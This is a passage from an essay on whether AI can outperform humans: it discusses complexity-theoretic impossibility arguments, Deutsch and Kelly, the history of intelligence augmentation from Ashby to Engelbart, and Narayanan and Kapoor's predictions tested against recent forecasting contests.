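Van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive and computer scientists went further and offered a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

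She also has an easy target. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a human might show in situation s. She needs a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the description of a situation. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. The margin, ε, may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too fast. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

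Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires grow astronomically as situations become more complicated. Their proof starts from an artificial puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver gets example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle guarantees that one of the two is true.

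Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could run it on the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat a coin toss, she would know the first case held, and if repeated attempts all failed, she would know the second did. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which no method can do, so her fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until somebody tests it rigorously. They don't deny that thinking is a kind of computation, and they say it's possible to explain the mind as one, but not feasible to rebuild it by learning from data.

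Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the inference from the puzzle to human behaviour. The puzzle is hard because its examples can come from almost any source, including sources designed to hide their pattern. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. For example, a chess player nearly always makes a legal move. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, so the lack of a fast solution to the puzzle doesn't show that Dr. Ingenia's problem has none.

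Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things computers already do. It uses no fact about human behaviour, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

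One idea for closing the gap in the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm, including those for encryption, whose results are designed to be unpredictable. Guerzhoy replies that people do such work with pen and paper, and that a learner that also saw the intermediate steps might find the task much easier. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for learning methods that suit the problem from the start, as some neural networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown human-like AI to be infeasible, not that it is feasible.

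Moreover, the theorem is about imitating people, not outperforming them. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess without imitating them. Even if the theorem held, a machine might be better than people at most intellectual work while remaining quite unlike them.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch believes machines could think as people do. But in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that they could not think in any higher way, because people are already "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain.

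Deutsch argues by analogy with computing. A simple calculator can do only a few kinds of calculation, but a machine that passes a fairly low threshold becomes universal, meaning that it can compute anything any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that explanation has a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it. He thinks that supposing part of the world is permanently beyond human understanding is no better than believing in the supernatural. In his view, a machine could therefore have more speed and memory than a person, but not a superior kind of understanding.

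Deutsch can use this to answer Bostrom's example of a sped-up chimpanzee that still could not do long division. In his view, chimpanzees are below the threshold and people are above it, so the gap between them is no reason to expect a similar gap between people and something else.

The part about computers is well established, but the part about explanation is a conjecture, because nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. A person with unlimited paper could carry out every step of any program by hand without understanding it. Some explanations might also depend on holding thousands of facts in mind at once, and a person reading them from paper can take in only a few at a time.

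Even if Deutsch is right, a machine whose only advantages were speed and memory could still be a superintelligence. A high-end AI chip does around a quadrillion simple calculations a second. A person doing one a second would need over 30 million years to do what the chip does in one second. In principle Magnus Carlsen could play as well as a chess program by working through its code by hand, but he would not finish a move in his lifetime. Deutsch would reply that people can gain the same speed and memory by using computers. Whether that is enough to keep up depends on how well people work with machines, which can't be inferred from universality.

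In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) accepts that all universal computers are equivalent if one ignores time, but argues that real thinkers have limited time. Some tasks are quicker and easier for a silicon chip and others for a brain, so he concludes that the two will think differently in practice.

### Whether minds can be ranked at all

Kelly considers this difference the main fact about artificial minds. He argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at most other things we care about. Nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly compares a ladder of minds to the old belief in a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, though every living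 species has been evolving for equally long.

Kelly also appeals to the engineering rule that improving a design in one respect usually makes it worse in another, so a mind that did everything would be worse at each task than a mind built for that task. He therefore expects many kinds of artificial minds, each better than us in some ways but none better at everything.

Kelly is right that intelligence has no natural single scale, but comparing machines and people task by task doesn't require one. If machines overtook people at one task after another, people would eventually be better at only a few tasks, even though there might never be a moment when machines became smarter than people overall.

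The rule about trade-offs is also weaker than it seems, because it applies only to designs with the same resources. A general-purpose system that uses a warehouse full of chips could do a specialised task worse than a specialised system of the same size and still beat a three-pound brain at both that task and general work. One program could also pass each request to whichever specialised system suited it best. Kelly himself notes that no single machine can beat an average human at every physical task, though machines as a class can beat us at running, lifting and cutting. Factory owners replaced a great deal of human labour without having one machine that did all three.

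In 2017 Kelly could find no evidence that the performance of AI was growing exponentially, as opposed to the money and computing power going into it. But METR's time horizon has kept doubling, which is some evidence of such growth, at least for software work.

### Limits on every thinker

Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider to find out what subatomic particles do, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Such delays could stop a superintelligence from curing ageing in an afternoon, but people face them too, and some of them also choose their experiments badly. Forecasting also involves some error that no person or machine can remove.

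Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, suggests that the theory of computation is a firmer basis for thinking about what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. The theory concerns how much work a problem requires, whoever does it. The clearest recent example is matrix multiplication. Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly, including when they run language models.

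Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two tables. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven. Dividing larger tables into four blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones, repeats the saving at every level and lowers the total to about n^2.81. Decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on whether it is 2 rested on a sense of how the world should be.

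The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI-generated proofs established this in two steps. An October paper showed that 9/4 is achievable, and a November paper proved that nothing lower is. The November paper shows that a faster method could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and the repeated shrinking would take them below it, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI also put the result about the exponent into a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify.

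The November paper also gives a minimum for every size of table. Multiplying two n-by-n tables with ordinary arithmetic takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, and no mind of any kind can find a general method that needs fewer.

This limit also means that a superintelligence could reduce the number of operations at that size by at most a factor of about three, compared with the best method people had found by 2024. This estimate ignores constant factors, which can be very large in practice. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could not play better than an attentive child, who can already play perfectly. Human ability may be close to the best possible in some tasks and very far below it in others, but few theorems show which.

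The discovery challenges both the view that machines can only repeat their training and the view that they will leave us behind in understanding. AI found both the method and the limit, after specialists had worked on the problem for more than fifty years and many had expected a different answer. But people could follow at least the method. Within a month of the October paper, Shpilka (2026) had explained it to other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had given a more elementary proof that spells out the method step by step, whereas OpenAI's proof had shown only that one exists. This fits Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine can explain to them, though here they understood the method only after AI had found it.

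## Attempts since the 1950s to extend human thinking with computers

Deutsch expects people to make up for their limited speed and memory by using computers. Several researchers set out to make this possible before personal computers existed. They differed widely on how much of the thinking the person should do.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby believed that society's problems had outgrown human intelligence. He didn't expect a genius to solve them, because tests of adults had found few IQs above 150 and none above 200. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared the search for a genius to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. Physical work changed only when engineers built steam engines, which let one worker control far more power than muscles could supply.

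Ashby's amplifier for intelligence was meant to amplify selection, because he treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who scribbles mathematical symbols at random will eventually write a true equation, along with many false ones. On this view, learning mathematics means learning to leave out the false ones.

Information theory measures selection in bits. One bit is a choice between two alternatives, and choosing one out of N takes log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green:

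- He chooses Green, which takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- His secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

His one-bit choice has led directly to a 15.6-bit choice, so Ashby counted this as amplification.

Ashby used the idea to answer an old objection, that a machine can select only what its designer made it select and therefore can't be more intelligent than its designer. A stoker can't create energy, but he keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Similarly, a designer can specify what a good answer must achieve and leave the machine to generate candidates until one passes. Ashby's Homeostat worked like this on a small scale. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and it kept changing its own settings at random until all four needles stayed in the centre. Ashby had given it about 300,000 combinations of settings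 without working out which would succeed.

The main difficulty is time. A plan with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100^1000 possible versions, far too many for any machine to try. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials, which take just over a day at one per second. Ashby had reason to hope that many social and economic problems would partly split up like this, though he admitted that nobody had studied the question properly.

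However, bits measure how many alternatives a selection rules out, not how much thought it takes. The secretary rules out 49,999 numbers by knowing the alphabet, but choosing between two plumbers might take judgment. Ashby's machine also does most of the selecting itself, so it is as much a precursor of AI as of intelligence augmentation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works similarly.

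### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to leave much more of the thinking to the person. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers as close as the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

Computer users at the time had to state a problem completely, hand it to a programmer and wait. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle that way. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with the programmer and receive a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week, long after the battle was over. Licklider wanted computers to respond fast enough that people could use them while still working out what the problem was.

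His evidence that this would help came from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six sets of results on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw what he needed to know within seconds.

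This was an informal record of one person, and Licklider admitted that the sample was inadequate. But his figure gives a rough limit on how much a clerical machine could have sped him up. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the other 15% of the work would still have gone at human speed, so he would have been 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 times as fast. The benefit might have been greater if a computer had also let him attempt more interesting problems. Licklider found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they needed.

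In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and run simulations. He had already seen the reverse in systems that engineers had tried to automate completely. The remaining human operators were there, as he put it, "more to help than to be helped," and mostly did the jobs that had proved too hard to automate.

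Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking in the distant future, but he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers together made the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. *Licklider 1960* (Karpathy, 2023) highlights the idea that augmentation may be a passing stage, but one long enough to be worth planning for. In mathematics the stage lasted more than sixty years, until AI began to produce major results such as OpenAI's 2026 proof that settled the exponent of matrix multiplication.

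### Engelbart's augmented person

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, thought Licklider's kind of machine was only part of what people needed. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, pointed out that everyone is already augmented. Nobody tackles a complicated problem with a bare brain. People use four kinds of help:

- *Artefacts* are physical objects, including pencils and computers.
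- *Language* includes the concepts people use to divide up the world, and the symbols they attach to them.
- *Methodology* means the procedures and strategies people use to organise their work.
- *Training* makes a person skilled enough to use the other three.

Someone who grew up without cars may have as good a brain as any driver but still can't drive through a city. Besides a car, they need to know what the signs mean, what to do at a junction, and how to do it all without stopping to think.

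Engelbart studied the person and these four kinds of help as one system, which he called H-LAM/T (Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained). The system as a whole would show more intelligence than an unaided person could, but he stressed that he was not trying to increase anybody's native intelligence. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's intellectual work, and he saw no reason why better systems shouldn't improve that work as much as engines had improved on travel by horse and sailing boat.

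To see how much a tool matters, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, it got bigger when he hurried, and his hand and arm got tired. He suggested that a civilisation with only pencils like this would have kept different records and done fewer calculations. Fewer people would have written out long arguments, and its language and ideas would have developed differently.

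The brick shows that a bad tool can make writing very unpleasant, but the effect on a civilisation's ideas is a guess. Improving a good tool also may not help as much as making it worse hurts, since people who can already write about as fast as they compose sentences may gain very little from a faster pencil.

Engelbart's better argument for expecting large gains was that one new tool can change how people use many others. He imagined a typewriter with a hand-held reader that could copy any passage from an earlier draft. A writer could put down ideas in any order and then quickly rearrange them. Because revising took less effort, the writer could keep more complicated notes, which would make new ways of filing and planning worthwhile. Engelbart wanted to redesign the tools, language, methods and training together, because much of the benefit would be lost if only the tool changed.

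### A self-improvement loop that ran through people

Engelbart recommended beginning with computer programmers. Improvement is easier to measure in programming than in most intellectual work, since a program either runs correctly or it doesn't. His researchers also had to write programs, so anything that made programmers more effective would speed up their research.

Engelbart proposed that groups of four to six people work on improving their own ability to do their job. They would build a simple tool, use it to build a better one, and repeat the process. Later, one group would continue improving the researchers' own tools while another adapted the results for outside users. Engelbart described the first group as lifting itself by its bootstraps, and the method became known as bootstrapping. He published this plan three years before Good described machines that design better machines. The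 main difference is that people in Engelbart's plan had to learn to use each new tool before building the next.

Learning can limit how fast such a loop runs. Suppose a team takes six months to build its first tool and six more to learn to use it well. Each tool doubles the speed of building the next, but learning to use each one always takes six months.

| Round | Building | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
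| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 6 months | 6.75 months |

However good the tools become, a round can't take less than six months unless the team also learns faster. Engelbart did want to improve training, but any training method has to work on an ordinary human brain, which doesn't improve from one round to the next.

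Engelbart originally recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he thought the researchers should simply start, because real progress would be obvious. If they saw no obvious gains after a year or so, they could become more scientific. This was a sensible way to get a new field moving, but it left little evidence of how much his work improved anyone's thinking.

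### What became of Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart got funding for his own laboratory in 1963 and later named it the Augmentation Research Center. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his work, everyone there used the new methods, including managers and support staff. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) notes that bootstrapping also gave Engelbart quick results to show the military agencies that paid for the work.

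On 9 December 1968 Engelbart presented his laboratory's system, NLS, to a full hall at a computer conference in San Francisco. For 90 minutes he sat at a console and operated a computer that was, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, 30 miles away. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Engelbart's "The Mother of all Demos"* (2015) describes this as the first time the world saw a computer mouse, hypertext (links from one piece of text to another), multiple windows and video conferencing with a shared screen. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* reports that engineers who were there remembered being awestruck, but Engelbart didn't get the response he had hoped for.

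In the 1970s several of Engelbart's researchers left for Xerox PARC, a nearby company research centre. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* credits PARC with refining many of his ideas. Late in the decade the Stanford Research Institute handed the remains of the laboratory to Tymshare, a firm that rented out computer time. The technology was moving away from Engelbart's design. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart* explains that he had planned for many users to share one powerful computer, whereas the personal computer gave each user a separate machine.

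Engelbart used two of the laboratory's devices together, with the mouse in one hand and a "keyset" in the other. The keyset had five keys, which the user pressed in combinations. There were 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, enough for the alphabet, so a trained user could type and point at the same time. The mouse spread across the world, but the keyset never became popular. People can learn to use a mouse within minutes, but they have to memorise the combinations before they can use a keyset. They also had less reason to learn it because they already had ordinary keyboards.

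Hypertext became the basis of the World Wide Web, and millions of people now edit shared documents. But few organisations took up the idea Engelbart considered central, a trained team that continually improves how it works. The institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* says that researchers and the market fell "way short" of what he had shown to be possible. Programmers are a partial exception, because they have continued to write tools for other programmers, as Engelbart recommended, though usually without redesigning language, methods and training together.

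It is hard to say what the world lost, because the experiments on NLS tested something much narrower than Engelbart's aim. In the late 1970s the researcher Teresa Roberts compared the text editor in NLS with three others, TECO, Wylbur and Wang. *Experimental Evaluation of the ZOG Frame Editor* (Robertson, McCracken and Newell, 1981) describes her speed test, in which expert users made 53 corrections to short documents. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues report that TECO and Wylbur were significantly slower than NLS and Wang. But Wang was an ordinary office word processor, so fast editing evidently didn't require Engelbart's whole system.

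The test may have been unfair to systems like Engelbart's. Robertson and her colleagues gave it to four users of their own program, ZOG, which stored information as a network of linked screens. They were about as slow as TECO users, and TECO was the slowest of Roberts's four editors. But Robertson's team had to cut up the documents to fit them into the network, which confused the users about what to correct. Engelbart had also hoped that people would understand complicated problems better, which a test of how fast they edit ordinary documents can't measure.

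### Vinge's comparison of two roads

By 1993 personal computers were common and the Internet was growing quickly. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most people who discussed the subject had AI in mind, but Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that amplifying human intelligence was probably "a much easier road" to it than AI.

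Vinge reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing a human mind. Adding to an existing human mind ought to be easier than first discovering what a mind is and then building an equivalent machine. He thought that someone with a doctorate and a good computer could already get full marks on practically any written intelligence test.

Vinge suggested several projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments and designing programs that took guidance from users as well as advising them. He also wanted software that would help a group work as a single organism. He considered the Internet the most promising project because it was advancing fastest and already connected huge numbers of people.

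Vinge was right that starting with a person gives the designer a long head start, but he wrongly assumed that AI developers would have to understand the mind first. They have instead trained programs on examples, without any agreed theory of how people think. Much of the text from which language models learn came from the Internet, which Vinge had hoped would amplify human intelligence.

Starting with a person also has a drawback, because the designer has to take the user's brain as it is. In Chalmers's terms, this makes AI the more extendible method. So augmenting people may be slower in the long run, even though it starts further ahead. Vinge, however, expected the two approaches to help each other, with AI research producing tools for people and research on such tools helping AI. The first has certainly happened, since chatbots are AI systems that people use to think with.

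Vinge had also hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building artificial minds, but decided that he couldn't. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying a few individuals might create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved through deadly competition, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be much kinder.

### Later tools for thought

Some designers still wanted computers to change how people think as well as to save them work. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), called these two aims cognitive transformation and cognitive outsourcing. Asking a machine a question and accepting its answer is outsourcing. A tool transforms thinking if it gives people new ideas they can keep using, as written numbers did for arithmetic.

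Their main example was a program for designing typefaces. They used a neural network that represented each typeface as a list of numbers. To find out what "bold" meant in this form, the program took the average of the bold typefaces and subtracted the average of the others. It could then make any typeface bolder:

new typeface = old typeface + s × (average bold − average non-bold)

The user controls s with a slider. The results were better than thickening every line, because the network had learned some of the rules that type designers follow, such as leaving enough white space inside each letter. Carter and Nielsen hoped that people who played with such sliders would come to understand those rules. The example shows that an AI system can be a tool for exploring as well as getting answers, but Carter and Nielsen didn't measure whether anyone became a better designer.

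Andy Matuschak and Nielsen came closer to measuring a lasting effect on people. In *How Can We Develop Transformative Tools for Thought?* (2019), they described Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing with short questions built into the text. Readers answer the questions as they read, then again at increasing intervals. Those who kept up with the reviews could still answer most of the questions after weeks without seeing them, so they could use what they had learned without the computer. However, the readers who persisted were probably unusually keen, and original work in quantum computing requires much more than remembering definitions.

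Matuschak and Nielsen also gave an economic reason why there are so few tools like this. A new way of presenting ideas can take years to develop, but competitors can copy it cheaply once it is public, so a company has little reason to pay for the work. This might partly explain why Engelbart's successors sold many separate devices and programs but did little research on whole systems of working.

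### Why better tools have not made better unaided thinkers

Computers have greatly reduced the preparation for thinking that took up 85% of Licklider's time. In 1960 he hoped for "thinking centres" that would do the work of libraries and be linked by fast communication lines. Anyone with a phone now has much of what he wanted. A researcher can find a paper in seconds, plot its data in a minute and discuss it with somebody on another continent, but reading it carefully takes about as long as it did in 1960.

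There is much less evidence that these tools have made people better at thinking without them. Engelbart never intended to raise native intelligence, so this is hardly a failure on his terms. The lack of evidence also doesn't rule out such an effect, because the people who built the tools seldom looked for one. Researchers have tested education and brain training, which do aim to improve unaided ability, far more thoroughly. But Licklider's partnership with his computer made sense only because he could do the remaining 15%, which the computer couldn't.

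The history also suggests that people take up new ways of thinking slowly, even when the technology works. In 1962, Engelbart expected that without a deliberate research effort, new equipment would reach the market gradually and people would change their habits a little at a time. The mouse became common only with the personal computers of the 1980s, and simultaneous editing of shared documents became common only in the 2000s, nearly forty years after the demonstration in San Francisco. Retraining wasn't the only obstacle, since computers were extremely expensive for much of that time and most people had no fast network connection, but the keyset failed to spread even though it was cheap to make.

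Language models remove part of this obstacle, because people can use them by writing ordinary sentences. Engelbart would probably have said that this deals only with the artefact. A hospital or law firm that gives its staff a chatbot still has to decide which tasks to give it, work out how to check the results, and then train everybody to work that way, perhaps while the next model is already being developed.

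## The view that people using AI will keep up with AI

Hospitals and law firms may take years to reorganise around AI, but the delay gives their staff time to learn to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect something similar for society as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people can stay in control of AI and that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

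When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool and that its effects will take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor say they can't be certain that AI will follow the same course, but it is their median expectation.

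### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. Like Kelly, they doubt that anyone can place different species on a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to talk about capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. For example, an AI system that can design a bridge has a capability, and it gains power if somebody lets it hire the builders.

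The distinction between capability and power matters to people who fear losing control of AI. They fear that AI systems will become more capable, gain power as a result, and use it against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop AI systems from gaining that power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could do this with a very capable system, so they concentrate on making sure it would use its power well.

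Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the idea to human history. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider modern people in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They regard AI as a further addition of the same kind, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can make other intelligences part of their own.

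The history is sound, and Engelbart made a similar point in 1962 when he said that everyone is already augmented. But it compares people with nearly identical brains, so brains could hardly explain the difference in what they could do. Biology matters much more in a comparison between people and chimpanzees, because access to a library doesn't make a chimpanzee any better at physics. History also shows how much tools can add to a human mind, but no earlier tool could do most of the thinking. A hunter with a spear still had to choose what to hunt, whereas an AI agent can choose its own next step.

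### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human thinking has important limits, especially its speed. They think this is why machines are so much better at chess, and they admit that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they argue that most work doesn't require fast reactions or long, fast calculations. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in control of the whole.

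They therefore expect that there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI will beat people as thoroughly as it does in chess. At many others, they think skilled people are already close to the best possible performance because of irreducible error, which even the best forecaster can't avoid because the outcome is partly random.

A common scoring rule makes the idea exact. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q. The forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between q and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is then

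penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecast. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 50% has an average penalty of 0.25, and someone who says 60% has 0.22. A perfect forecaster says 70% and still has 0.21, so nobody could beat the forecaster who says 60% by more than 0.01.

However, the probability of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70% averages two equally common kinds of election, one in which the government has a 90% chance of winning and one in which it has a 50% chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart can't average below 0.21. One who has done enough research to tell them apart will average 0.09 on the first kind and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 overall, so some of the error that looked irreducible came from ignorance. People could therefore be close to the best score achievable with the information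 they have time to collect, and still be some way from the best score possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They admit that the wording needs care, because people have small, well-known weaknesses, such as limited patience, and it isn't clear how much AI could gain from these before the prediction would count as wrong.

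### Forecasting since the prediction

Forecasting bots were far behind people when the essay came out. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a series of contests between a team of bots and a team of professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
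|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

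Other comparisons show AI at about the level of skilled people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity here means that their results were statistically indistinguishable, as De Neufville explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time. The Cup is weaker evidence than Wilson's contests, because De Neufville compares its results to exhibition matches and its questions cover many kinds of events, not only the geopolitical ones in the prediction.

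Parity is consistent with the prediction, since an AI that only equals trained people hasn't outperformed them. But Narayanan and Kapoor set no deadline, and a tie can't show whether the bots have reached a limit or will go on to outperform people. The bots' score should settle around zero if people are already near the limit, and become clearly positive if they aren't. The improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to distinguish these outcomes, because chance could easily have produced it. The contests show that AI caught up roughly between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but they don't yet show whether it will stop there.

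There are some reasons to think it won't. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. An AI can now do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Research of this kind lowered the penalty in the election example. It also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor underrated speed. Forecasting an election doesn't require quick reactions, but a forecaster who works that fast can check far more evidence before the deadline.

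De Neufville adds that the agents still have obvious faults. They can't open some web pages that people can read, they are sometimes too confident, and they sometimes misapply probability. If they can match professionals despite faults that developers can probably fix, it would be surprising if human performance were the limit.

Profits from betting might be even stronger evidence, since a market price already combines many people's judgment. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both were describing their own products, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Turning $35 into $2 million takes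 nearly 16 doublings, which would require a lot of luck for one trader but is less remarkable as the best result among many thousands. A bot can also make money by reacting to news faster than other traders, even if it is no better at predicting events months ahead.

Most of these results concern simple questions, such as whether a party will win an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that people making decisions often need conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. It is still unclear whether AI is as good at these. They are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won.

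Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, according to de Neufville. If the professionals on Metaculus did so, then the tie was between bots and people with AI, which is the comparison that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor. People with AI would then have kept up so far, but a year of better AI tools would have helped the bots far more than it helped the professionals, who had led by 20 points.

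### Persuasion when something is at stake

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because it concerns people acting against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise how people have interpreted *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study that included several tests of persuasion. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a factual claim after talking to an AI, and they lost nothing by saying it had changed their minds. In others they could lose a little, for example by giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any pressure. The researchers who ran the tests acknowledged this limitation and said they were measuring what the model could do, not running a social science experiment.

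These tests therefore can't show whether an AI could talk people into something dangerous or ruinous. A convincing test would need participants with something to lose, and trained human persuaders for comparison. Researchers can do this with small sums of money, but they can't ethically try to talk people out of their savings. Results with small sums might not apply to large ones, since people usually think harder when they have more to lose.

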